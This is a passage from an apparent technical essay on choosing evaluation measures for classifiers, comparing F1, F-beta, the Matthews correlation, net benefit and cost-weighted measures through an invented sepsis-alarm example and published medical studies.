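David Hand and Peter Christen found a related problem while studying record linkage, the task of finding records in different databases that refer to the same person or thing. In Hand and Christen's *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, they rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 - w) × precision, where w = events / (events + flagged cases).

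F1 is an average of precision and recall, weighted in the ratio of flagged cases to events. That ratio is 62:100 for A, 100:100 for C and 600:100 for B, so recall gets 62% of the weight for A, 50% for C and only 14% for B, the model with the best recall. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler, since the importance of recall should depend on the problem and not on the classifier.

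The low weight on recall is compatible with B having the highest exchange rate for a miss, because w applies to percentages and K to individual errors. B's precision is a share of 600 flags, so removing one false alarm hardly changes it, whereas catching one more event adds a full percentage point to recall.

How much the shifting weights matter depends on whether F1 should be viewed as a weighted arithmetic mean. As a harmonic mean, F1 always gives precision and recall equal weights, so a defender could say that nothing shifts. The objection based on the exchange rate between precision and recall is stronger because that rate doesn't depend on how the formula is written.

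To use F1 fairly, Hand and Christen propose setting the thresholds so that all models flag the same number of cases. The weights are then the same for every model, and F1 ranks the models by the number of events they catch, so it adds nothing to a direct count of detections. If the hospital can make 100 visits and picks at random within a group where necessary, C catches about 80 events, A 60 and B 16. With 600 visits, B catches 95, C 81 and A 62. The choice between B and C therefore depends on how many visits the hospital can make.

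### F-beta

Van Rijsbergen knew that users differ in how much they care about recall, and he included a parameter β for this:

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) = (1 + β²)TP / (β² × events + flagged cases).

With β = 1, this formula gives F1. Larger values favour recall and smaller ones favour precision. He described β as how many times as important recall is as precision, but he defined importance by the point where a small gain in one measure offsets an equal loss in the other. In this formula, that happens when recall is β times precision (the chapter states this ratio upside down). A β of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm.

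The best threshold follows from the same steps as before. One more flag with probability p adds (1 + β²)p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if p exceeds F-beta/(1 + β²). The implied exchange rate is

K = (1 + β²)/F-beta - 1,

which is never below β². Under F2, the most common choice for favouring recall, a miss counts for at least four false alarms. The actual figures are 5.3 for C, 6.7 for A and 9.5 for B, so K still differs between models.

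| | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.741 | 0.271 | 0.800 | C |
| F2 | 0.649 | 0.475 | 0.800 | C |
| F5 | 0.609 | 0.797 | 0.800 | C |
| F6 | 0.606 | 0.837 | 0.800 | B |

C's score is the same for every β because its precision and recall are equal. Setting B's score equal to C's gives β² = 25.7, so B scores higher than C only when β exceeds about 5.1. At that point both models score 0.80 and the implied K is 26.7/0.80 - 1 = 32, the same exchange rate at which B's weighted error total falls below C's. A team that chose F2 as a precaution would still select C, which has 20 misses.

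A team also cannot find a single β that corresponds to its own K. To make K equal to 19 at each model's best threshold, β would have to be 3.4 for A, 3.6 for B and 3.9 for C. The right β depends on a score that itself depends on β, so using K directly is easier.

Piérard and colleagues show that the effect of β also depends on which models are being compared. In a medical imaging contest with 16 entries, varying β produced 44 different rankings, and any β of at least 1.508 gave the same ranking as recall alone. For the three sepsis models, β must reach 5.1 to give the recall ranking. Piérard and colleagues suggest choosing β so that the ranking is equally far from the precision and recall rankings, a compromise that does not take harm into account. For the sepsis models, this gives β = 2.9, with C first and A and B tied.

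Another of their results matters more for rare events. As prevalence approaches zero, F-beta with any fixed β ranks models in the same order as precision does, and recall stops mattering. The sepsis models show this if each keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate while the prevalence changes:

| Prevalence | F1 of A | F1 of B | F1 of C | Highest F1 | Lowest cost at K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
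| 10% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 | C | B |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.80 | C | C |
| 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.42 | A | C |

The best model may rightly change with prevalence, because rarer events leave more room for false alarms. But F1 shifts towards precision too early. At a prevalence of 0.1%, F1 and F2 both select A, which misses 40% of events, even though C is the better choice for a team with K = 19. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) proposes modified F-beta scores whose best classifier keeps its recall above a minimum as events become rarer. These scores guard against the shift, but users still have to choose the parameters that set the minimum.

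### F-star and the Matthews correlation

Christen and colleagues recommend F-star, TP / (TP + FP + FN), to anyone who wants an interpretable version of F1. It is the share of cases that were both events and flagged, out of all cases that were either. Gilbert calculated the same ratio for Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884. F-star is 0.59 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.67 for C.

F-star fixes the problem that F1 isn't a proportion of anything in particular, but it equals F1/(2 - F1), so it always ranks models in the same order as F1. Its reciprocal is the implied K (1/0.67 is 1.5 for C), so F-star at least makes the hidden exchange rate easy to see.

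The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the flags and the outcomes, coded as 0 or 1. It uses all four cells of the table, including true negatives, and swapping the class labels doesn't change it. It ranks the sepsis models in the same order as F1, with 0.76 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.80 for C. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) explains why true negatives make so little difference when events are rare. As the number of true negatives grows without limit, the MCC approaches that geometric mean, which is 0.76 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.80 for C.

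The Matthews correlation coefficient does not include K either. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) shows that no fixed set of costs and benefits would always rank classifiers in the same order as the coefficient or F1. Whatever a team's real costs are, each measure will misrank some pairs of classifiers.

### Where F1 is a reasonable choice

F1 suits search problems, which it was developed for. Someone searching the web cares about the relevant pages and doesn't give the search engine credit for leaving out billions of irrelevant ones. Powers, otherwise a severe critic of F1, calls it "not unreasonable" when only one class is of interest.

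Object detection is similar. A program that draws boxes around pedestrians could draw a box of almost any size around any pixel, and nearly all of those boxes would be true negatives. Their number depends on how you count possible boxes, so accuracy, specificity and the ROC curve have no clear meaning. Precision, recall and F1 avoid this problem because they don't use true negatives.

F1 is also useful for a quick comparison before anyone has agreed on costs. A detector that never gives an alarm has an F1 of zero, though its accuracy can be high when the events it should detect are rare. A model with both higher precision and higher recall than another also has the higher F1. F1's hidden weighting of precision and recall therefore affects the ranking only when one model has better precision and the other better recall, which a team can check from the two figures.

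Critics think even this concedes too much. Van Calster and colleagues advise against F1 for medical prediction models, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends replacing F-beta and the Matthews correlation with expected cost in all classification tasks. For systems that must not miss dangerous events, the critics have the better case. Comparing models by cost on the same test requires only K and the numbers of misses and false alarms, so it works for pedestrian detection even though nobody can count the true negatives. If the team can't agree on one K, it can still work out the value at which the preferred model changes. For B and C, that value is 32 false alarms per miss, and people who disagree about the exact K may well agree on whether it is above or below 32.

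## Deciding which error to minimise

Once a team has counted each model's misses and false alarms, it needs only K, the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss, to work out which model does the least harm. K depends on what happens to people after each kind of error, so the team can't get it from a test set.

### What happens after each error

| | Sepsis alarm | Automatic braking for pedestrians |
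|---|---|---|
| After a miss | Treatment starts late | The car may hit the pedestrian |
| After a false alarm | A nurse makes an unnecessary visit | The car brakes hard, and the car behind may hit it |
| Who bears the miss | The patient | The pedestrian |
| Who bears the false alarm | The nurse, and other patients who wait longer | Passengers and other drivers |
| Who could still catch a miss | Staff on their next round | A driver who is watching the road |

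A miss should count only for the harm that a flag would have prevented. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a heart drug that causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of people who take it. Suppose the side effect is as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, a patient's risk of a heart attack must be at least 10% for the benefit to match the harm, because 10% of 10% is 1%. If the drug prevents 20%, the threshold drops to 5%. K, the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, rises from 9 to 19, although heart attacks are no worse. By the same reasoning, missing a sepsis patient should count for nothing if the alarm would have sounded only after doctors had started antibiotics.

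A later check on flagged cases makes false alarms less harmful. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a flag sends a cell sample to an expert or leads to a tissue test. The study's results are interpreted at thresholds from 5% to 30%, or K from 19 to about 2.3. K may be lower if a flag leads straight to an invasive procedure. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so K is 4 and the threshold is 20%.

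Misses do less harm on average when staff later check unflagged cases. If staff on their rounds find a share s of the missed patients early enough to prevent any harm, K falls to (1 - s) × K. A hospital that sets K at 50 for a miss nobody catches, and expects its rounds to catch 60% of misses in time, should use K = 20. It should measure that share among patients the model misses, since both the model and the nurse may miss a patient with unusual symptoms.

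Sometimes a trial provides the costs. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, studied a model that predicts death within 12 months, which Stanford Hospital could use to decide whom to offer a conversation about their wishes for future care. From a randomised trial and national spending figures, they estimated the cost of each outcome:

| | With the conversation | Without it | Difference |
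|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who should have it | $28,613 | $37,085 | $8,472 saved |
| Patient who doesn't need it | $14,970 | $11,646 | $3,324 spent |

K is 8,472/3,324, or about 2.5, which gives a threshold of 28%. These figures include only health spending. Anyone who also values giving patients the care they want would choose a higher K.

### Asking people for an exchange rate

Without such data, a team has to ask people who understand the consequences. The most direct question is how many needless interventions they would accept to catch one event. Their answer is K. Asking for the total number of interventions they would accept gives K + 1 instead, because one of them finds the event. The difference is minor when K is 50 but large when K is 2.

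Vickers and colleagues describe another way to find K. Most doctors would agree that a man with a 1% risk of aggressive prostate cancer doesn't need a biopsy and that a man with a 99% risk does. An interviewer raises the low figure and lowers the high one until the doctor is unsure whether to do a biopsy. The risk at that point is the threshold, and K is calculated from it.

Which error to minimise depends on the intervention and the patient. Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds above 20% unreasonable for prostate biopsy, and find 2% or 3% hard to justify because the procedure is painful and can cause sepsis. A threshold that low might be plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. A patient with young children may also want a lower threshold than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

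People who find abstract ratios difficult can make decisions about individual patients instead. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, adapt a procedure with four steps:

1. Explain to doctors how a risk threshold reflects costs and benefits.
2. Show them real or invented patients, each with an estimated risk and important details such as age.
3. Ask whether they would treat each patient.
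4. Work out the range of thresholds from their decisions.

The result may be several thresholds. In one of their examples, the right threshold for aggressive cancer surgery is 10% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, who have less to gain from it. A patient with a predicted risk of 15% should then have the operation if younger but not if older. The hospital can use one model for both groups, with K = 9 for younger patients and K = 4 for older ones.

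If people refuse to quantify the harm of a missed event, the team can set a minimum recall instead, though any minimum also implies a trade-off between missed events and false alarms.

### The three sepsis models at different exchange rates

With a false alarm as the unit of cost, the total for each model is its false alarms plus K times its misses:

| | Total cost | K = 0.5 | K = 19 | K = 50 | K = 2,000 |
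|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 40K | **22** | 762 | 2,002 | 80,002 |
| B | 505 + 5K | 507.5 | 600 | **755** | 10,505 |
| C | 20 + 20K | 30 | **400** | 1,020 | 40,020 |
| Flag everyone | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | **9,900** |
| Flag nobody | 100K | 50 | 1,900 | 5,000 | 200,000 |

The best choice changes at the values of K where two totals are equal. As K rises, it changes from A to C at K = 0.9 (where 18 = 20K), from C to B at the K of about 32 found earlier, and from B to flagging everyone at K = 1,879 (where 5K = 9,395). Below K = 1/30, even A's few false alarms outweigh the cases it catches, so the hospital should flag nobody.

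Model A has the lowest cross-entropy of the three models as delivered, but it is therefore the best choice only for a hospital that considers a needless visit worse than a missed case of sepsis, and hardly any hospital would.

The totals assume that each model flags only its high-risk group, as all three do at thresholds from 0.5% to 15%. The values at which the best choice changes remain correct outside that range if the hospital flags whichever groups keep each model's total lowest. At K = 1,879 the threshold is 0.053%, which equals the risk in B's low-risk group, so a hospital following B's predictions would start flagging everyone in that group.

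The value of K at which the better choice changes from C to B is less certain than it looks, because it depends on few missed patients. If B had missed 10 patients instead of 5, B and C would be equally good at K = 48.5. A team whose K is near 40 needs more data to be confident in its choice. For a team that must decide now, Vickers and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They give the example of someone who has to catch a bus and has timed two routes, which took 30 and 35 minutes on average. Taking the quicker route makes sense even if the difference could be due to chance.

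### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually express the same comparison as net benefit. At threshold t, for n patients,

net benefit = TP/n - FP/n × t/(1 - t).

Since t/(1 - t) equals 1/K, net benefit is the number of detected events minus 1/K times the number of false alarms, all divided by the number of patients. At K = 19, C has a net benefit of (80 - 20/19)/10,000 = 0.0079. This is as good as detecting about 79 events among the 10,000 patients with no false alarms.

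Net benefit and total cost always rank models in the same order at a given threshold. Since each miss is an event without a flag,

FP + K × FN = K × events - K × (TP - FP/K).

The number of events is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest total cost has the highest net benefit. Millard and colleagues prove the same equivalence for a cost measure in which the costs of the two errors always add up to 2.

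A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, along with lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. These are some points on the curves for the sepsis models, multiplied by 10,000 to make them easier to read:

| Threshold | K | A | B | C | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 60.0 | 89.9 | 79.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 60.0 | 84.7 | 79.6 | -102 |
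| 3% | 32.3 | 59.9 | 79.4 | 79.4 | -206 |
| 5% | 19 | 59.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 | -421 |
| 10% | 9 | 59.8 | 38.9 | 77.8 | -1,000 |

A is never the best classifier in this range, so the hospital can reject it without agreeing on K. It then only has to decide whether its threshold is above or below 3%.

Comparing a model with flagging everyone is useful when that is the current practice. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of men with raised levels of a prostate protein, who routinely have biopsies. At a risk threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 needless biopsies per 100 men with no increase in missed aggressive cancers. At thresholds below 2% or 3%, biopsying every man is better than using the model.

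Millard and colleagues suggest adding a line for the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve. For model C, recalibration changes nothing at thresholds between 0.5% and 15%, but it could raise the net benefit for a hospital with a threshold of 0.1% from 80.0 to 90.1 per 10,000 patients.

Net benefit doesn't include the burden of running the model. Suppose B needs a blood test from every patient and C doesn't. Vickers and colleagues propose asking doctors how many people they would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 1,000, each test counts as losing 1/1,000 of a detected case, so the team subtracts 0.001 from B's net benefit. At K = 50, B's advantage over C is only 0.00053, so the blood test would make C the better choice.

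### When nobody can agree on one value of K

The exact value of K matters only if the decision curves cross within the plausible range. The curves for B and C cross between 1% and 5%, so a team whose plausible range is 1% to 5% may want to average over it. Flores and colleagues derive versions of cross-entropy and the Brier score that average over such a range. A practitioner sets the lower limit at the probability below which intervening would do more harm than any realistic benefit, and the upper limit at the probability above which nobody would demand more certainty before acting.

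For a range of 1% to 5%, the cross-entropy version takes three steps:

1. Raise every prediction below 1% to 1%, and lower every prediction above 5% to 5%.
2. Calculate the cross-entropy, and subtract what a perfect model would score within these limits, with 5% for every event and 1% for every non-event.
3. Divide by the width of the range in log-odds, which is 1.65.

In step 2, each of A's 40 misses contributes ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 and each of its 2 false alarms contributes ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041. Correct decisions contribute nothing. A's score is (40 × 1.61 + 2 × 0.041)/(10,000 × 1.65) = 0.0039. The same calculation gives 0.0020 for C and 0.0017 for B, so A, which has the lowest cross-entropy, comes last. C's overconfidence no longer matters, because 0.001% and the correct 0.20% both become 1%.

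In the published formulas, the cross-entropy version lacks a minus sign, and the Brier version, like the ordinary Brier score, gives twice the average cost.

Flores and colleagues also recalculated an example from a 2017 critique of the Brier score by Assel and colleagues. In simulated data with a prevalence of 20%, a highly specific test had a much better Brier score than a highly sensitive one (0.14 against 0.41), but the sensitive test had the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.17 against 0.10). Limiting the Brier score to thresholds from 5% to 20% gave the sensitive test the better score (0.12 against 0.18). Flores and colleagues also applied these scores to breast-cancer prevention, where guidelines disagree about the treatment threshold.

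### How to average over a range

The result can depend on the method of averaging, even if everyone agrees on the range. The three sepsis models flag the same patients at every threshold from 1% to 5%, so each kind of average is equivalent to using a single K:

| Average over thresholds of 1% to 5% | Equivalent K | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, spread evenly over the log-odds | 39.0 | B |
| Cost, spread evenly over the thresholds | 32.3 | B and C tie |
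| Net benefit, spread evenly over the thresholds | 32.2 | C, by a tiny margin |

Spreading the weight over log-odds gives more of it to low thresholds, where a miss is worst. The last two rows differ for another reason. Net benefit counts every detected event as 1 at all thresholds and changes only the penalty for a false alarm. The cost measure changes both values and keeps their sum constant.

Millard and colleagues show that neither assumption is generally right. With two osteoporosis drugs, for instance, the benefit of treating someone who would have had a fracture is the same for both drugs only if the better drug's higher price exactly offsets its greater effect. For prostate biopsies, older men tend to have higher thresholds because they have fewer years to gain and more complications. Both costs therefore change with the threshold. This fits the cost measure better than net benefit,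 though the costs may not change in the exact proportions that the cost measure assumes.

Some researchers average net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, sums it over thresholds from 5% to 50%. This is reasonable only if a missed case does the same harm at every threshold in the range.

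### Two other scores for uncertain conditions

Zhu and colleagues' weighted Brier score replaces fixed limits with a smooth curve of weights, usually a Beta distribution, whose two parameters set its shape. The curve can represent uncertainty about K or real differences between patients. In one simulation, two calibrated models had the same AUC (0.831) and the same Brier score. When low thresholds were given more weight, the second model had the better weighted score (0.073 against 0.096) because it discriminated better at those thresholds.

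A smooth curve can put weight on unexpected thresholds. Zhu and colleagues use Beta(2, 8) as an example curve for a population in which many people have a K of about 7. For the sepsis models, it gives scores of 0.0020 for C, 0.0032 for A and 0.0063 for B. B does badly because 57% of the weight is on thresholds above 15.8%, where it flags nobody. A hospital with a threshold near 3% needs a different curve, but the peak alone doesn't define one. Beta(4, 98) peaks at 3%, where B and C perform equally well, but its average threshold is 3.9%. This is equivalent to a K of 24.5, so C scores best.

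Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can't easily say how spread out such a curve should be, and prefer explicit limits. Zhu and colleagues reply, in effect, that an exact spread isn't necessary, since the two curves they considered sensible for their real data gave consistent rankings. But when models are as close as B and C, small changes to the curve can affect the ranking.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* addresses uncertainty about prevalence instead. Its prevalence-adjusted log score fixes K and averages net benefit over a range of prevalences, spread evenly over the log-odds. Suppose K is 19 and the hospital expects a prevalence between 1% and 10%. With each model's recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, the average net benefit is 0.035 for B, 0.032 for C and 0.024 for A. B wins even though C is better at the test set's prevalence of 1%. (The published score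 also gives credit for true negatives, which adds the same amount for every model.)

The three scores require different information and make different assumptions:

| Score | What may vary | What the team must supply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range-limited cross-entropy or Brier score | K | Lowest and highest plausible thresholds | Prevalence doesn't change |
| Weighted Brier score | K | A curve of weights over thresholds | Prevalence doesn't change |
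| Prevalence-adjusted log score | Prevalence | K, and the lowest and highest plausible prevalences | Events and non-events each look the same everywhere |

All three also assume that people treat the model's output as a probability and set the threshold accordingly. The last assumption in the table is more plausible when diagnosing an existing disease, which causes the symptoms, than when predicting a future event from its causes. But if new patients arrive earlier in sepsis, their symptoms will be milder and recall may fall. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that letting both K and prevalence vary leads to formulas that are hard to compute and interpret.

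### Putting the costs into training

Instead of changing the threshold, developers can make misses more expensive during training by multiplying the loss on every event by K. This changes the probabilities that the model learns. If an event has true probability q and the model predicts p, the expected weighted loss is

-K × q × ln p - (1 - q) × ln(1 - p).

The slope is zero where K × q × (1 - p) = (1 - q) × p, which gives

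p = Kq/(Kq + 1 - q).

In other words, weighting multiplies the odds of the event by K. The new prediction reaches 0.5 when Kq is at least 1 - q, which means that q is at least 1/(1 + K). A threshold of 0.5 on a perfectly trained weighted model therefore flags exactly the same cases as a threshold of 1/(1 + K) on the true probability. With K = 19, the predictions change as follows:

| True probability | Prediction after weighted training |
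|---|---|
| 0.28% | 5% |
| 0.40% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 15.8% | 78% |

A team should apply only one of the two corrections. If it trains with a weight of 19 and also lowers the threshold to 5%, it will flag everyone with a true risk above 0.28%. A 0.28% cutoff corresponds to K = 361, which is 19 squared. If model A had been trained with this weight, its low-risk group would get a prediction of 7.1%, which is above the 5% threshold, so nurses would have to visit all 10,000 patients.

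Developers can easily make this mistake when one person trains the model and another sets the threshold. The second person can recover ordinary probabilities from a weighted model by dividing the predicted odds by the training weight. With a weight of 19, a prediction of 50% becomes 5% again. Copying events has the same effect as weighting them, so balancing the training data when prevalence is 1% multiplies the odds by 99, whatever the hospital's K.

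Liu found that the correction repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE. SMOTE adds artificial events, which change what events look like as well as how common they are, so developers who use it have to recalibrate on real data.

### When weighted training still helps

If the model can learn the true probabilities, changing the threshold can achieve anything that weighting can. Real models have limits, however, and weighting can influence which patterns they learn.

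Suppose a very simple algorithm can divide the patients into only two groups, and must choose between the groupings used by A, B and C. It gives each group the probability that minimises its loss:

| Summed loss | A's grouping | B's grouping | C's grouping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 269 | 305 | 194 | C |
| Events weighted by 19 | Over 2,000 | 1,745 | 1,732 | C |
| Events weighted by 50 | 5,405 | 2,823 | 3,466 | B |

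At K = 50, B has the lowest total cost, and only weighted training produces it. Changing the threshold after training can't turn C into B, because C puts 20 events in the same group as 9,880 non-events. Weighting gives more importance to low thresholds but still averages over all of them, so it won't always produce the grouping with the lowest total cost.

The evidence on real data comes mostly from resampling. In *Tipping the Balance*, researchers retrained published models on ten clinical data sets, with more than 600,000 patients, after balancing the classes in three ways. AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For a model predicting survival in sepsis patients, all three methods left the AUC at 0.70 but raised the Brier score from 0.067 to about 0.225.

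The one clear gain in AUC was for low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The researchers suggest that discarding non-events may have changed how the trees divided the data.

Like Elkan, they recommend training on the original data and accounting for costs in the threshold. This is a sensible default, but the experiment didn't cover weights in the loss or milder forms of resampling. Many developers may not notice the damage, since none of the 71 empirical studies that *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reviews reports a measure of calibration. A team that tries weighted training should convert the predictions back to ordinary probabilities and compare them with the unweighted model's at its own K. Weighted training is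 also practical when the software fixes the threshold at 0.5.

### When staff can check only a few cases

The threshold formula assumes that someone can respond to every flag. If nurses can make only M visits, the hospital may have to visit the M patients with the highest predictions, whatever their probabilities. Flores and colleagues show that K then has no effect on the ranking of models. With exactly M flags, the total cost is

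FP + K × FN = M + K × events - (1 + K) × TP.

Only TP differs between models, so the best model is the one that detects the most events in its top M cases. Precision and recall at M rank the models in the same order.

In the sepsis example, if nurses choose whom to visit at random within each risk group, C detects more events than B until the hospital can make about 510 visits. Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC when the number of visits is unknown. B has the higher AUC, so following that advice here would be a mistake unless the hospital has enough staff to make more than about 510 visits. It is safer to compare how many events each model detects over the plausible range for the number of visits.

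K matters again if the hospital can make fewer visits than its limit. Suppose the limit is 600 visits and K is 19. B detects more events than C if the hospital makes all 600, but C's low-risk patients have a risk well below the 5% threshold, so a hospital using C should stop after the first 100 visits. Its total cost is then 400, compared with 600 for B.

A daily limit causes losses that may not show in an annual total. If nurses can make 10 visits a day and the model flags 15 patients on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, the average matches their capacity, but 5 patients go without a visit on Monday. Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 days at Stanford Hospital, where an average of 9.4 patients a day entered the general medicine service. About 29% of the patients in their sample, or roughly 2.7 a day, needed a conversation about future care. They limited successful conversations to between one and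 four a day and counted any further correct flags as misses.

Limited capacity and early discharge could both greatly reduce the model's benefit, because even a better classifier would do little for patients whom nobody had time to see. More than half of hospital stays lasted three days or less, and arranging a conversation could take several days. Jung and colleagues concluded that offering conversations after discharge would probably help patients more than adding staff on the wards.

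Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, define realized net benefit as the benefit that remains under such limits, and give formulas for estimating it before a hospital starts using a model. In one of their examples, the hospital has only three intensive-care beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false alarm that occupies a converted bed does more harm.

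The threshold should rise with the harm done by a visit. Suppose K is 50 for the sepsis hospital's regular nurses, which gives a threshold of about 2%, and calling a nurse from another ward does five times as much harm as an ordinary visit. K then drops to 10 for visits by those nurses, and the threshold rises to about 9%. Patients in B's high-risk group, whose risk is 15.8%, would still get a visit if it meant calling a nurse from another ward, but a patient with a 5% risk would get one only if a regular nurse was free.

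## Studies in which the measure changed the chosen model

The three sepsis models are invented, so they show only that changing the measure can change which model is chosen. Researchers have found the same kind of reversal in comparisons of cancer tests, risk models and standard machine-learning methods. But some of these comparisons also use calculated data, and in others the differences are small.

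### A test with high recall against one with high specificity

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, worked out the results of four kinds of comparison under the Brier score and under net benefit. In one, a surgeon needs to know whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, which it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does fairly little harm, while leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence. One test has 95% specificity and 50% recall, and the other has 50% specificity and 95% recall.

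| Per 1,000 patients, 200 of them with spread | High-specificity test | High-recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Brier score | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.393 | 0.418 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 5% | 0.098 | 0.169 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Assel and colleagues calculated the Brier scores and net benefits, and the other figures follow from the same recall and specificity. The high-specificity test scores better on accuracy, F1, the Brier score and cross-entropy, although it misses ten times as many patients whose cancer has spread. The AUC is 0.725 for both tests. At a threshold of 5% (K = 19), the high-recall test has a much higher net benefit. The difference of 0.071 is equivalent to about seven more detections per 100 patients.

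The high-recall test avoids 90 misses but adds 360 false alarms, or four for each miss avoided. It is therefore better for anyone whose K is above 4. The two tests tie at K = 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%.

Calculating a Brier score for a yes-or-no test requires turning its results into probabilities, which Assel and colleagues did in two ways. The simpler way treats a positive result as 100% and a negative result as 0%, so the Brier score is the share of errors, as in the version that Flores and colleagues recalculated. The scores in the table use observed frequencies instead. With the high-specificity test, 71% of patients with a positive result and 12% of those with a negative result have cancer in the nodes. With the high-recall test, the figures are 32% and 2.4%. Using these probabilities, the high-recall test has the lower loss at thresholds from 2.4% to 20%, and the high-specificity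 test has the lower loss from 20% to 71%. Over all thresholds together, the high-specificity test's advantage above 20% is larger than the high-recall test's advantage below it, under both the Brier score and cross-entropy.

The observed frequencies also reduce the difference in net benefit between the two tests. Patients who test negative on the high-specificity test still have a 12% risk, so a surgeon with a threshold of 5% should remove their nodes too. The surgeon would then operate on everyone, for a net benefit of 0.158 instead of 0.098. The high-recall test still has a higher net benefit, 0.169, but the advantage is about one detection per 100 patients instead of seven.

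The Brier score can also favor the wrong test when false alarms are the worse error. With a prevalence of 70% and a threshold of 80% (K = 1/4), a test with 90% recall and 80% specificity has a better (lower) Brier score than one with 80% recall and 90% specificity (0.109 against 0.121), but a lower net benefit (0.39 against 0.44).

Assel and colleagues also point to published studies that relied on the Brier score. In one study of Zika infection, a diagnostic rule with 81% recall and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than a rule with 29% recall and 97% specificity. In another study, researchers used Brier scores to choose models of how patients respond to fertility treatment, then recommended the models to help doctors decide on a dose.

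The calculated tests show that the Brier score can rank the wrong test first, but not how often this happens among real candidates. Assel and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected the score to do badly. They also acknowledge that net benefit agrees with clinical judgement partly because the threshold already reflects that judgement.

The same group later also found a problem with F1. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, used a cancer-detection scenario in which missing a cancer can be fatal and a biopsy is invasive but much less harmful. F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity, but the test with the highest recall had the highest net benefit.

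### One model with its risks shifted up or down

Another 2017 scenario compares versions of a single risk model with an AUC of 0.75, again at a prevalence of 20%. One version overestimates risk by adding 1 to the log-odds of every prediction, and another underestimates it by subtracting 1.

| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risks | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
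| Overestimated risks | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Underestimated risks | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Flag everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |

Of the two shifted versions, the one that underestimates risk has the better Brier score, but the one that overestimates risk has the higher net benefit at all three thresholds. Cross-entropy would rank them in the same order as the Brier score. For a patient with a true risk of 16%, the overestimating version predicts 34%, with an excess cross-entropy of 0.083, and the underestimating version predicts 7%, with an excess of 0.054.

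This reversal should worry a team less than the one between the two tests. Both versions rank patients identically, so recalibration would turn them into the same model. At a threshold of 5%, the version that overestimates risk is hardly better than flagging everyone (0.1583 against 0.1579). Overestimation does little harm there because flagging nearly everyone is close to the best policy.

### A breast-cancer model tuned to a 2% threshold

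Flores and colleagues found a reversal in real data from the US Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's risk data set. The decision is whether to offer a woman tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer. The risk threshold for recommending it is 1.66% in an older standard, 3% in the US Preventive Services Task Force's guidance, and often 2% in other sources. The exchange rate K therefore lies between 32 and 59.

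They compared two logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without, and two sets of boosted decision trees. They trained one set of trees with an internal decision threshold of 2%. The last column of the table is cross-entropy limited to thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

| | AUC | Cross-entropy | Range-limited cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without density | 0.601 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
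| Logistic regression with density | 0.606 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Boosted trees | 0.574 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| Boosted trees tuned to 2% | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

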